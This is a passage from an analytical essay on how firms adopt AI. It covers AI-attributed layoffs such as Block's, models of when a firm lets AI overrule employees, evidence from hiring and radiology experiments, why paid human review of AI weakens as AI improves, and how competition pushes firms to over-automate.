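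Even if the exposure did cause the investment, the firms may not have wanted more control over their staff. Harford, He and Qiu describe a simpler incentive: firms turn to automation and AI when they expect workers to remain hard to hire. News of discrimination or unpaid wages could put off applicants, so a company might invest in AI because it can't fill its vacancies. Either motive would produce much the same pattern in the data. The data also all predate generative AI, and a firm that advertises for machine-learning engineers may not be using them to automate anyone's decisions.

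Unions can raise pay and organise complaints, which should make automation more attractive to firms, but they also make workers better able to stop it. *From Resistance to Collaboration*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, finds that unionisation held back AI investment at US public firms, especially where employees felt their jobs were insecure. The investments that did go ahead added more to the value of unionised firms, most clearly where labour relations were good.

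### Investors and the AI label

Shareholders can gain from job cuts that don't raise productivity. The wages a firm saves become profit, at least until the missing work starts to reduce sales. If investors also believe AI will do that work, they may see the cuts as a sign of strength, whereas they might have seen ordinary layoffs as a sign of trouble.

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs because of AI. Its shares rose 22% in after-hours trading (Reuters, *Jack Dorsey's Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands*, 2026). Chief executive Jack Dorsey said a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could do more and do it better.

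Investors also learned about Block's earnings and profit forecast that day. *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports adjusted earnings of 65 cents a share, one cent above forecasts, and revenue slightly below them. An extra cent per share can hardly explain a 22% jump. But Block also predicted about $12.2 billion of gross profit for 2026, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes 4,000 Jobs to Lead 'AI-First' Overhaul* (Republic World), and that good news could account for some of the rise.

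Figures for output per employee can also make such a cut look more productive than it is. If Block meets its targets, gross profit per employee will double from $1 million in 2025 to about $2 million in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The predicted profit would be only about $1.2 million each for the original 10,000 employees, so most of the improvement comes from dividing by fewer people. Earning that profit with 6,000 employees would still be an achievement, but in February it was a forecast.

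Block may have used AI partly as a label for cuts it wanted anyway. The company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Less than three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that hundreds of employees had learned their jobs were at risk in annual performance reviews. February's large cut was the first that Block attributed to AI, according to DL News' *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring*.

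Block's leaders reject this reading. Dorsey admitted that the company hired too many people during the pandemic but said it had corrected this by mid-2024, and its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune that the cuts were not about bloat. They would have reason to say so whether or not it was true. The record doesn't show whether Block found a more appealing explanation for its latest savings or its tools had recently become good enough to replace people.

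AI can also lead to layoffs without taking over anyone's work, when a firm cuts its payroll to help pay for the technology. Amazon laid off 16,000 people in January 2026, and DL News reports that its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, attributed the layoffs to cost cutting as the company spent more on AI.

Huang told the University of Miami it was "really alarming" that the stock market was rewarding firms for cutting their workforce. Block's share price is a striking example, but one company isn't enough to establish how investors usually react. Researchers would need to compare layoffs that firms attributed to AI with similar layoffs that they didn't, and separate investors' reactions to the layoffs from their reactions to any earnings news on the same day.

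### Betting on better machines

Managers may accept a small gain now because they expect a large one soon. Fortune reports that Block's leaders wanted a "bold, decisive" restructuring to match where they believed the world was heading. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Dorsey predicted most companies would make similar cuts within a year.

By itself, though, the prospect of a better machine gives a firm a reason to wait. Suppose a team of clerks costs 100 a year, while a machine costs 105 this year and will cost 70 next year. A firm that could reorganise overnight would keep its clerks this year, switch next year and save 30.

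Switching early makes sense if a firm needs time to learn how to use the machine. Suppose a firm gets only half of any saving in its first year with the machine, because staff are still redesigning the work and finding out where the machine fails. If the firm waits until next year to switch, it saves 15 that year. If it switches now, it loses 5 this year but saves the full 30 next year, for a total of 25. Its accounts for this year would show that automation had made it less productive, even though switching was the right decision.

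That conclusion depends on how confident managers are that the machine will improve, and on whether they can reverse the decision. Suppose the machine might still cost 105 next year. If the firm could then bring back its clerks at no cost, switching now would pay as long as the chance of improvement was above one in three. If the clerks could not be brought back and the firm had to keep the machine, the chance would have to be above one in two. Being able to reverse the decision is therefore worth money, and a company loses some of that value when it lays off its experienced staff. Keeping part of the old team, or running the machine on only some of the work, would let the firm learn whether the machine improves while it can still go back.

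Better machines can also change the result for society. In the first example, society is 10 worse off if the machine costs 90, but 10 better off if it costs 70. Critics who look only at this year's savings may condemn a switch that turns out well. The assessor loses 20 at either price, and the firm has no reason to count that loss when it decides how early to switch.

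## When does a firm let the machine overrule its people?

A firm that adopts AI often keeps its staff and must then decide whose answer to follow when they disagree. It needs to consider more than which is right more often, because its choice also affects the quality of the human answers. People work less hard on a question when they expect a machine to decide it.

### Authority and effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of authority by having an AI, rather than the superior, search for the best project. The AI succeeds with probability *E* and picks the project that is best for the firm, worth *B*. An employee succeeds with probability *e*, but picks a personal favourite that is worth only a fraction α of *B* to the firm. For example, a lorry driver might choose a route through a friend's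 town to have lunch there. If both searches fail, the firm does nothing and earns nothing.

If the AI has authority, its pick stands whenever it has one, and the employee's pick counts only when the AI has none. If the employee has authority, it works the other way round. The firm's average payoff is:

- AI authority: *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B*
- Human authority: *e* × α*B* + (1 − *e*) × *E* × *B*

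If the employee worked equally hard whether or not the AI had authority, the firm would do better to give the AI authority. The results differ only when both the AI and the employee have an answer, and in that case the AI's answer is worth more to the firm. But when the AI has authority, the employee's effort is wasted whenever the AI has an answer, so the employee works less hard and may "fall asleep at the wheel". When the employee has authority, effort also falls as the AI improves, because the AI's choice is a tolerable fallback, but it falls less.

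The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the simplest version of the model. The firm's favourite project is worth 100 to the firm, and the employee's favourite is worth 90 to the firm. The employee values the AI's pick half as much as their own favourite.

| AI finds an answer | Employee finds one, if the employee decides | Firm's payoff | Employee finds one, if the AI decides | Firm's payoff |
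|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 83.0 | 80% | 77.6 |
| 40% | 80% | 80.0 | 60% | 72.4 |
| 80% | 60% | 86.0 | 20% | 83.6 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 92.4 | 5% | 95.2 |

The firm should leave the employee in charge until the AI finds an answer about 88% of the time. But with no AI, the employee in this version always finds an answer and the firm gets 90. So the firm would do better with no AI than with any of these except the last, even if they were free. When an AI with authority goes from finding an answer 20% of the time to 40%, the firm gets about 5 less, because it loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the better AI.

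This is why Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may deliberately choose a less reliable AI. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which is biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid relying on it.

Both results require an employee whose effort responds strongly to the AI's performance. If effort barely responds, a better AI is always worth having. Once *E* reaches α, the firm should give the AI authority no matter how hard the employee would work, because even an employee who always finds an answer gives the firm only α*B*.

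The paper is pure theory. Its model leaves out the employee's wage, so the firm never has a reason to drop the employee just to save money. Including wages would favour the machine. Except in the extension on bias, the AI in the model gives either the right answer or none. Real systems can be confidently wrong, and including such mistakes would favour keeping someone who can reject the AI's answer.

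### Helpful but not worth the time

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. They distinguish prediction from judgment, which people must supply when they can't specify a decision's goal for the machine. An insurer's system might predict a 70% chance that a pipe burst, but someone still has to decide how bad it is to refuse a genuine claim compared with paying a false one.

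They also show that people will hand some decisions to a machine even when human input would improve them. A firm might do this partly because its employees' time costs money. If a clerk's review of a small claim is worth £3 on average but costs £5 of her time, the insurer does better without it. If the same review of a large claim is worth £40, the insurer should move her to large claims.

A firm may not keep people even if they improve on a machine's decisions. But if people make the machine's decisions worse, removing those people would save the firm money and lead to better decisions. Much of the research is about whether people make the decisions worse.

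### Managers who hired against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The main measure of success was how long workers stayed, because half left within 99 days and the firms had paid for weeks of training.

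The test itself helped. Workers hired after it was introduced stayed about 25% longer than the firms would otherwise have expected. Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test missed, the managers who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

In data on 445 managers and 91,000 hires made with the test in place, managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires. Those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired in a later round, so they can be compared directly with the people chosen ahead of them. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed roughly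 14% longer than the reds whom managers had preferred, and yellows stayed roughly 12% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues checked output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign that the managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

The study was not an experiment. Its data also didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The pattern held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes that explanation less likely. They didn't recommend ending discretion altogether, but their suggestions included limiting it for managers who made many exceptions, giving managers more feedback on their hires, and tying pay more closely to results.

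### People, machines and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

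When people outperformed the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also 73% accurate, but people alone scored 81% and the two together reached 90%.

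In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, once AI is better than people at a task, their involvement makes decisions worse than the AI's would be alone. The experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, so AI has probably overtaken people on many more tasks since then. Results still varied enormously between experiments, and few experiments resembled a workplace where people had done the job for years.

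In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. Some readings came with an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both or neither. A panel of five experienced chest specialists supplied the standard for a correct diagnosis.

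The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates didn't improve their average performance, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a patient had no disease, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Having the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

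Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and the AI puts the chance of disease at 40%, mostly because of that shadow. The AI's estimate adds little information, but a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence becomes too confident that the patient is ill.

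These mistakes change the best way to divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate, assuming that each reading by a radiologist costs $10. For one type of finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is expensive enough, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The most accurate arrangement reduced errors and saved $4.90 a case compared with having a radiologist read everything.

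Those shares come from a 2019 image classifier, so they don't indicate how many cases a current system should handle. The radiologists' advantage came partly from the clinical history, which was hard to use in training the AI for logistical and privacy reasons. A hospital that solved those problems could remove much of the reason for keeping the radiologist.

A firm can also combine human and machine judgments without asking a person to interpret the machine's estimate. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out.

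Adding people to a decision can improve on an AI even when each person is less accurate than the AI. If an AI is right 80% of the time, two doctors are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 83% of the time. The gain disappears if the doctors see the AI's answer first and copy it. A hospital might pay two doctors for such a small gain on a difficult diagnosis, but an insurer would not pay two extra people to review a claim for a water-damaged ceiling.

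### Interviewing is not deciding

Research on hiring in 2025 and 2026 used newer AI. In the best-known study, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that filled customer-service jobs in the Philippines for large firms. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

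In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, though the company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI's interviews covered more topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters used. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports that people hired from the AI group were no less productive.

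But a human recruiter made the hiring decision in every group, after reviewing the interview and a separate language test. When AI conducted the interview, recruiters gave the interview less weight and the test more. They also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The experiment is good evidence for letting AI conduct this kind of interview, but it did not test what happens when AI makes the offers.

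*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, notes that the study also covers only one recruitment company, one labour market and one family of jobs. The study's own paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, come closer to comparing human and machine judgment. They advertised technology jobs in the US and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score the same set of about 1,000 recorded interviews. A year later they looked up the applicants' careers. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a job and how senior it was.

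The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and an applicant's first answer influenced how they rated the rest. They also bunched their ratings together, which made it harder to tell good applicants from average ones.

A firm could reasonably take this as a reason to trust the AI's score over a recruiter's, but the study measured success in the labour market generally, not performance in the advertised job. Most of the largest US companies used the same AI tool. If some of the applicants' later employers relied on it too, its scores would predict who got hired even if they were poor predictors of who was good at the work. Avery and colleagues also compared the AI with recruiters working separately, so their study doesn't show whether a recruiter who saw the AI's score would have improved on it.

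### Why bad overrides don't settle the matter

Overrides can make decisions worse on average even when some of them are well worth keeping. Suppose a firm's staff overrode the machine 100 times last month, improving 40 decisions and spoiling 60. Banning overrides would have produced 20 more good decisions. But suppose 30 of the overrides came from assessors who had visited the property, and 25 of those were improvements. Allowing overrides only after a visit would have produced 40 more good decisions than full discretion, twice the gain from a ban.

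In practice, the firm has to recognise the good overrides in advance. It could do this by type of case, as Agarwal and colleagues did in a calculation that used the AI's estimate to decide which X-rays a person should read. It could also do this by person. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they were better at spotting relevant information that it lacked. With so few judges, luck may account for some of the difference. Among the radiologists, 48% improved with AI help, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would.

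Averages can also miss rare disasters. For example, overrides might cost an insurer £100,000 a year in slightly worse decisions. Once a decade, on average, the system might fail in a new way, perhaps by accepting a wave of forged invoices, and lose £3 million. If claims staff would catch half of these failures in time, they would save an average of £150,000 a year, more than their overrides cost. But in nine years out of ten the insurer's data would contain no such failure, and an analyst would correctly report that overrides had lost money that year.

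This argument depends on people catching the failure. If they caught only a fifth of such failures, they would be worth £60,000 a year and the insurer should let them go. Catching the failure also may not require someone to approve every claim. A person watching the daily total might notice a wave of forged invoices sooner than a clerk who sees them one at a time. Rare disasters are a good reason to keep someone who can stop the system, but a weaker reason to have people check each decision.

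Even an accurate record of past decisions is incomplete. A bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. It eventually learns whether a loan officer was right to approve someone the system would have refused, but never whether the officer was right to refuse someone the system would have approved. Hoffman and colleagues could partly avoid this problem because some of the applicants whom managers passed over got a job later.

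A firm that compares only how well recruiters and AI score finished interviews can also miss the effects on applicants who drop out earlier. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, asking applicants to record their answers without an interviewer cut the share who continued by about 53%, compared with not asking for an interview, and deterred some of the best qualified. Asking for a live online interview cut the share by 20%. In *Better Together* (2025), another hiring experiment, only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30–40 minute AI interview completed it.

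The most serious difficulty is that the firm chooses what counts as a good decision. In the model by Athey and colleagues, α measures how closely an employee's choice matches the firm's interests. A clerk who approves a doubtful claim because the customer is probably telling the truth lowers α, just as a driver who detours for lunch does. If wrongful denials save the insurer money and few customers appeal, its data will show that such overrides are expensive mistakes. Ending them would raise the insurer's profits, but some customers would lose money they were owed.

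Human discretion can also harm outsiders. Athey and colleagues' other example of a badly aligned employee is a hiring manager who wants to discriminate by race or gender. The AI tool that Avery and colleagues studied would have put over 10 percentage points more women on the shortlist than the recruiters did. Jabarian and Henkel found that 3.3% of applicants reported gender discrimination after AI interviews, compared with almost 6% after human ones. Giving people less influence in these cases would probably have helped some of the applicants they treated unfairly.

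Overall fairness figures can be as misleading as overall accuracy figures. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service, covering about 497,000 records of candidates matched to vacancies. The audit found disparities by salary, by age and among people who belonged to more than one group, even though the system looked fair overall.

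## Why does human checking weaken as the machine improves?

As a machine improves, the person checking it finds fewer mistakes and has less reason to look for them, so a company can have a person approve every decision and still get very little checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they find that firms must pay people much more to stay vigilant as AI errors become rarer. A firm may then give up on human checking even when a person and an AI together would do the job best.

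### The price of attention

Suppose an AI processes supplier invoices, and a reviewer checks each one before the company pays it. The AI gets an invoice wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer catches a share *e* of those errors. Careful checking is slow and tiring, so it costs the reviewer ½κ*e*², where κ measures how hard the work is. The company can't see how carefully the reviewer looks, so it pays an amount *R* for each invoice that turns out to be correct. The reviewer's expected gain per invoice is:

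*R* × (1 − *p* + *pe*) − ½κ*e*²

As the reviewer takes more care, expected pay rises at the rate *R* × *p* and the cost of effort rises at the rate κ × *e*. The reviewer does best when these rates are equal, so *e* = *Rp*/κ. To get a given level of care *e*, the company must therefore pay *R* = κ*e*/*p*.

Suppose κ is $2, the company wants the reviewer to catch 80% of errors, and each missed error costs it $500. The check then avoids an average loss of *p* × *e* × $500 per invoice.

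| AI error rate | Pay per correct invoice | Loss avoided per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $16 | $40 |
| 1% | $160 | $4 |
| 0.1% | $1,600 | $0.40 |

The reviewer's effort costs only $0.64 per invoice in all three cases. The pay has to be so much higher because a reviewer who approves everything unread still gets paid for nearly every invoice.

At a 10% error rate, the company pays $16 to avoid a loss of $40, so the check is worthwhile. The paradox appears at 1%, where a check that takes $0.64 of effort would still prevent $4 of losses, but the company would have to pay $160 to get it. At 0.1%, the same check would prevent only $0.40 of losses, less than the effort it takes, so the company shouldn't want it even if it could watch the reviewer work. Some of the decline in checking is therefore sensible.

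*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates when checking stops being worthwhile for a worker who takes into account all the clean-up time that missed errors cause. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to fix it, and 600 to clean up after a missed one, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts contain an error. But to be 95% confident that an AI is this reliable, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Trusting the AI too much also wastes more time than trusting it too little. If it errs 9% of the time, a worker who believes the rate is ten times lower loses about 34 minutes per task, including the clean-up, compared with about 7 minutes for one who believes it is ten times higher.

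The payments in the table are so large because the company cannot fine the reviewer. If it could, then at a 0.1% error rate it could get the same effort by paying about $0.96 per invoice and fining the reviewer $1,600 for each missed error. A reviewer who caught 80% of errors would miss one in every 5,000 invoices, so the fines would average only $0.32 per invoice. But at 240 invoices a day, even a careful reviewer would owe $1,600 about once a month, and few people would accept the job.

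### What the company can do instead

At a 1% error rate, the cheapest option in this example is to drop the check and lose an average of $5 per invoice. The company could also keep the reviewer on a salary that doesn't depend on errors. In the model, a reviewer paid this way approves whatever the AI proposes. The company has the same losses and also pays the salary, but it can tell customers and regulators that a human approves every payment. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that such arrangements can create "the illusion of control".

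A company that can't accept the errors might delay adopting the AI. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative suggests the paradox helps explain why many AI projects stall after early success, but gives no data.

The last option is to choose a less reliable AI, as in the model by Athey and colleagues. Suppose a missed error costs $10,000. An unchecked AI that errs 1% of the time costs the company an average of $100 per invoice. With an AI that errs 10% of the time, the company can pay a reviewer about $19 per invoice to catch 95% of the errors, and the remaining errors cost an average of $50 per invoice. The less reliable AI is then about $31 cheaper per invoice, but only because the reviewer catches nearly every error. If the reviewer caught 80%, the remaining errors would cost $200 per invoice, and the company would do better with the more accurate AI and no reviewer.

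It also helps if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of invoices overall, but all its errors are among the 5% in foreign currencies. Its error rate on those is 20%, so the company can catch 80% of the errors by spending $8 on each foreign-currency invoice, or about $0.40 averaged over all invoices, and reviewers can ignore the rest. This fails if the AI starts making mistakes on other invoices.

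### Planting errors for people to find

Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem affects random spot checks, bonuses for reaching an accuracy target, and pay based on agreement between reviewers, as well as fixed payments per correct answer. If the AI errs 0.1% of the time, a perfectly diligent reviewer achieves 100% accuracy and one who does nothing achieves 99.9%. Pay based only on accuracy therefore has to rise very steeply over that narrow range to reward effort.

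With a fixed amount per correct answer, the cost grows in proportion to 1/*p*, as in the table. For accuracy-based pay in general, Yin and colleagues prove only that the cost grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p* when the reviewer doesn't mind risk. As the error rate *p* falls from 10% to 0.1%, that logarithm only triples, while 1/*p* rises a hundredfold.

The general proof also assumes a single pay rule that has to work at every error rate. In theory, a company could avoid the rising cost by changing its rule as the AI improves. At a 0.1% error rate, it could pay about $1,950 for each batch of 1,000 invoices with no errors left after review. The reviewer would then choose to catch 80% of errors and earn the bonus on about 82% of batches, so the bonus would average $1.60 per invoice. However, the company would need to know the right answer for all 1,000 invoices, and a careful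 reviewer could still lose $1,950 by missing one error.

Yin and colleagues propose a more practical solution, which is to plant cases where the machine is known to be wrong. The company mixes these "sentinel tasks" into the reviewer's queue and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. Data-labelling firms already use test questions with known answers. A reviewer can pass most of those by copying a good AI, but copying always gives the wrong answer on a sentinel task.

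If 5% of the invoices are sentinels, the reward for effort depends on that 5% and not on the AI's own error rate. To get an 80% catch rate, the company sets the bonus at $32, so that 5% of it equals κ*e*, or $1.60. Since the reviewer earns the bonus on 80% of sentinels, the company pays 0.05 × 0.8 × $32 = $1.28 per invoice, plus the cost of preparing the sentinels.

At a 1% error rate, the company now pays $1.28 to avoid a loss of $4, so a check that was unaffordable at $160 becomes worthwhile. At 0.1%, it would still pay $1.28 but save only $0.40. If each error costs $500, this level of checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.32%. If each error cost $50,000, it would remain worthwhile until the AI made only about one error in 31,000 invoices.

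The method depends on reviewers not recognising the planted sentinels. A company can easily make sentinels by altering correct AI answers, but the results may look unnatural. If reviewers come to believe that a normal-looking invoice has only a 1% chance of being a sentinel, their catch rate in the example falls from 80% to 16%. If they can recognise every sentinel, they have no reason to check the real invoices.

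The company can instead reuse real AI errors that people corrected in the past. These look authentic, but they may not prepare reviewers for new kinds of failure, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. Yin and colleagues tested their method only on simulated reviewers and had to assume how those reviewers would respond to pay.

### Choosing not to look and failing to see

In the contracting model, people neglect their checks because checking isn't worth the effort to them. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that such rational neglect can lead people to follow an AI less accurate than they are. Suppose a right answer earns someone $1, a wrong one costs them $1, and working out the answer takes effort worth $0.20 to them. If they would be right 90% of the time, they do better to accept the AI's answer whenever it has more than an 80% chance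 of being right.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could change this by having 180 people classify distorted images with AI advice. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus whenever they classified an image correctly on their own. A third group also earned 3p, but could get a 6p bonus for their own work only on images where the AI had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved results. The bonus on every image led some people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy.

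Rational neglect can also appear suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to the AI and verify the result, or delegate it without verifying. A small change in the AI's accuracy or the worker's skill can change which option is best, and the worker then switches completely, so a manager might get little warning before verification stops.

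Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can affect even people who want to get the answer right. A reviewer might approve an incorrect invoice because the AI raised no warning, or reject a valid one because the AI wrongly flagged it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found such errors in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and found that training and instructions did not prevent them. The review links automation bias to complacency, in which people handling several tasks pay too little attention to the automated one.

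That research predates modern AI, but people who supervise AI agents often face the same conditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. After many permission requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper with no new experiment, but user studies support part of its case. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who checked an agent's work missed small but important errors. A clearer display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

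A bonus may fix neglect but do little for bias, so a company needs to know which problem it has. It could raise the bonus for a random half of its reviewers and compare how many planted errors each half finds. If the better-paid half finds no more errors, the company should consider changing the work itself, for example by giving reviewers fewer cases, removing competing tasks, or having them record their own answer before they see the AI's.

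Existing experiments don't always separate reduced incentives from complacency. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications. Those with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, according to Ethan Mollick, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. Harvard D3, a research institute, says the idea behind the study is that better AI gives people less incentive to make an effort. Mollick describes the recruiters as lazy and careless, which would fit complacency just as well.

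### Losing the skill to check

Even a motivated and attentive reviewer may no longer know how to do the job. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators, for example when they remain responsible for abnormal conditions. Operators must then handle the hardest situations after automation has removed most of their practice.

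*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites several studies of how using AI affects people's skills. In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before they began using AI routinely, and 22.4% of the time afterwards. High-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but once it was taken away they scored below classmates who had never used it. Programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed and were worse at reading and debugging code on their own.

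The students and programmers were learning something new, so those studies are better evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill than that it makes experts lose one. The colonoscopy study examined experts who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures, but it was observational. Bauer (2026) notes in *The Institutional Window* that other researchers dispute whether AI caused the decline and that the colonoscopy paper carries a correction.

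Bauer also models what share of the work people must do themselves, rather than approving the AI's output, to keep their skills constant. For radiologists working with an AI that fails 10% of the time, the share is 92%. With the same settings and an AI that fails 1% of the time, it would be about 99%. The share rises because the model assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures, which become rarer. That assumption is too strong, since people can also learn from ordinary cases and planted errors. Still, the model shows why a reliable machine may provide too little practice by itself.

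Vigilance also costs more when reviewers lose skill. If out-of-practice reviewers find the invoices twice as hard to check, κ rises from $2 to $4. The company must double the sentinel bonus to $64 and pay $2.56 per invoice to keep the catch rate at 80%. The check then stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 0.64%, instead of 0.32%, so the company has a reason to drop it sooner.

Firms can keep people in practice by giving them some cases without AI or by making them commit to a judgment before they consult it. Singh and colleagues report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. Such practice lowers output now if the AI is better at the work, and employees can take the skills to another employer. But in the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm may also use practice to attract workers who want to build their skills. It then has most reason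 to invest in people who are already nearly as good as the AI, whereas a firm that only wanted a backup for the AI would invest most in the least skilled.

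## Does competition push firms further than they would choose together?

When a firm lays people off, they spend less, but most of the lost sales are other firms' sales, so the firm has little reason to count them when deciding how much to automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this effect and concludes that rival firms automate more than is good even for their own profits.

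### The layoff trap

In the model, *N* identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. Automating a task saves the firm *s*, the wage minus the machine's cost. It also costs the whole sector ℓ in lost sales, because the displaced worker spends less. The firms share the market equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/*N*, and its rivals lose the rest. Each further task is harder and more expensive to integrate, with the cost rising from zero for the first task to *k* for the last.

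A firm stops automating when integrating the next task would cost as much as it gains:

- A firm acting alone automates (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks.
- Firms acting jointly would automate (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an example in which a machine costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their wages in the sector, and displaced workers replace 30% of their lost income. If the wage is 100, *s* is 70 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. The table sets *k* equal to the wage and shows profits and pay per 100 of the original wage bill.

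| Who decides | Tasks automated | Change in profit | Change in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms jointly | 35% | +6.1 | −24.5 |
| Five rivals | 63% | +2.2 | −44.1 |
| Very many rivals | 70% | 0 | −49.0 |

When very many firms compete, their owners gain nothing from a technology that cuts the cost of a task by 70%, while the workers lose almost half their income.

Knowing this doesn't help the firms. If five of them agreed to stop at 35% and one secretly went on to 63%, that firm would gain 3.9 and the other four would lose 7.8 in total. Each firm's best rate is 63% whatever the others do, so no voluntary agreement holds. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, Ganz (2026) identifies this as an example of what Marx called coercive competition, in which rivalry forces firms into choices that make sense for each firm individually but harm them all.

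So-so automation makes the trap worse. Suppose the machine costs 80 and integration costs nothing. Each of the five firms gains 20 − 7 = 13 on every task it automates, so they all automate everything. Each then ends up with 20 − 35 = −15 per task, and would have been better off if nobody had bought the machine.

### Better AI and the automation tax

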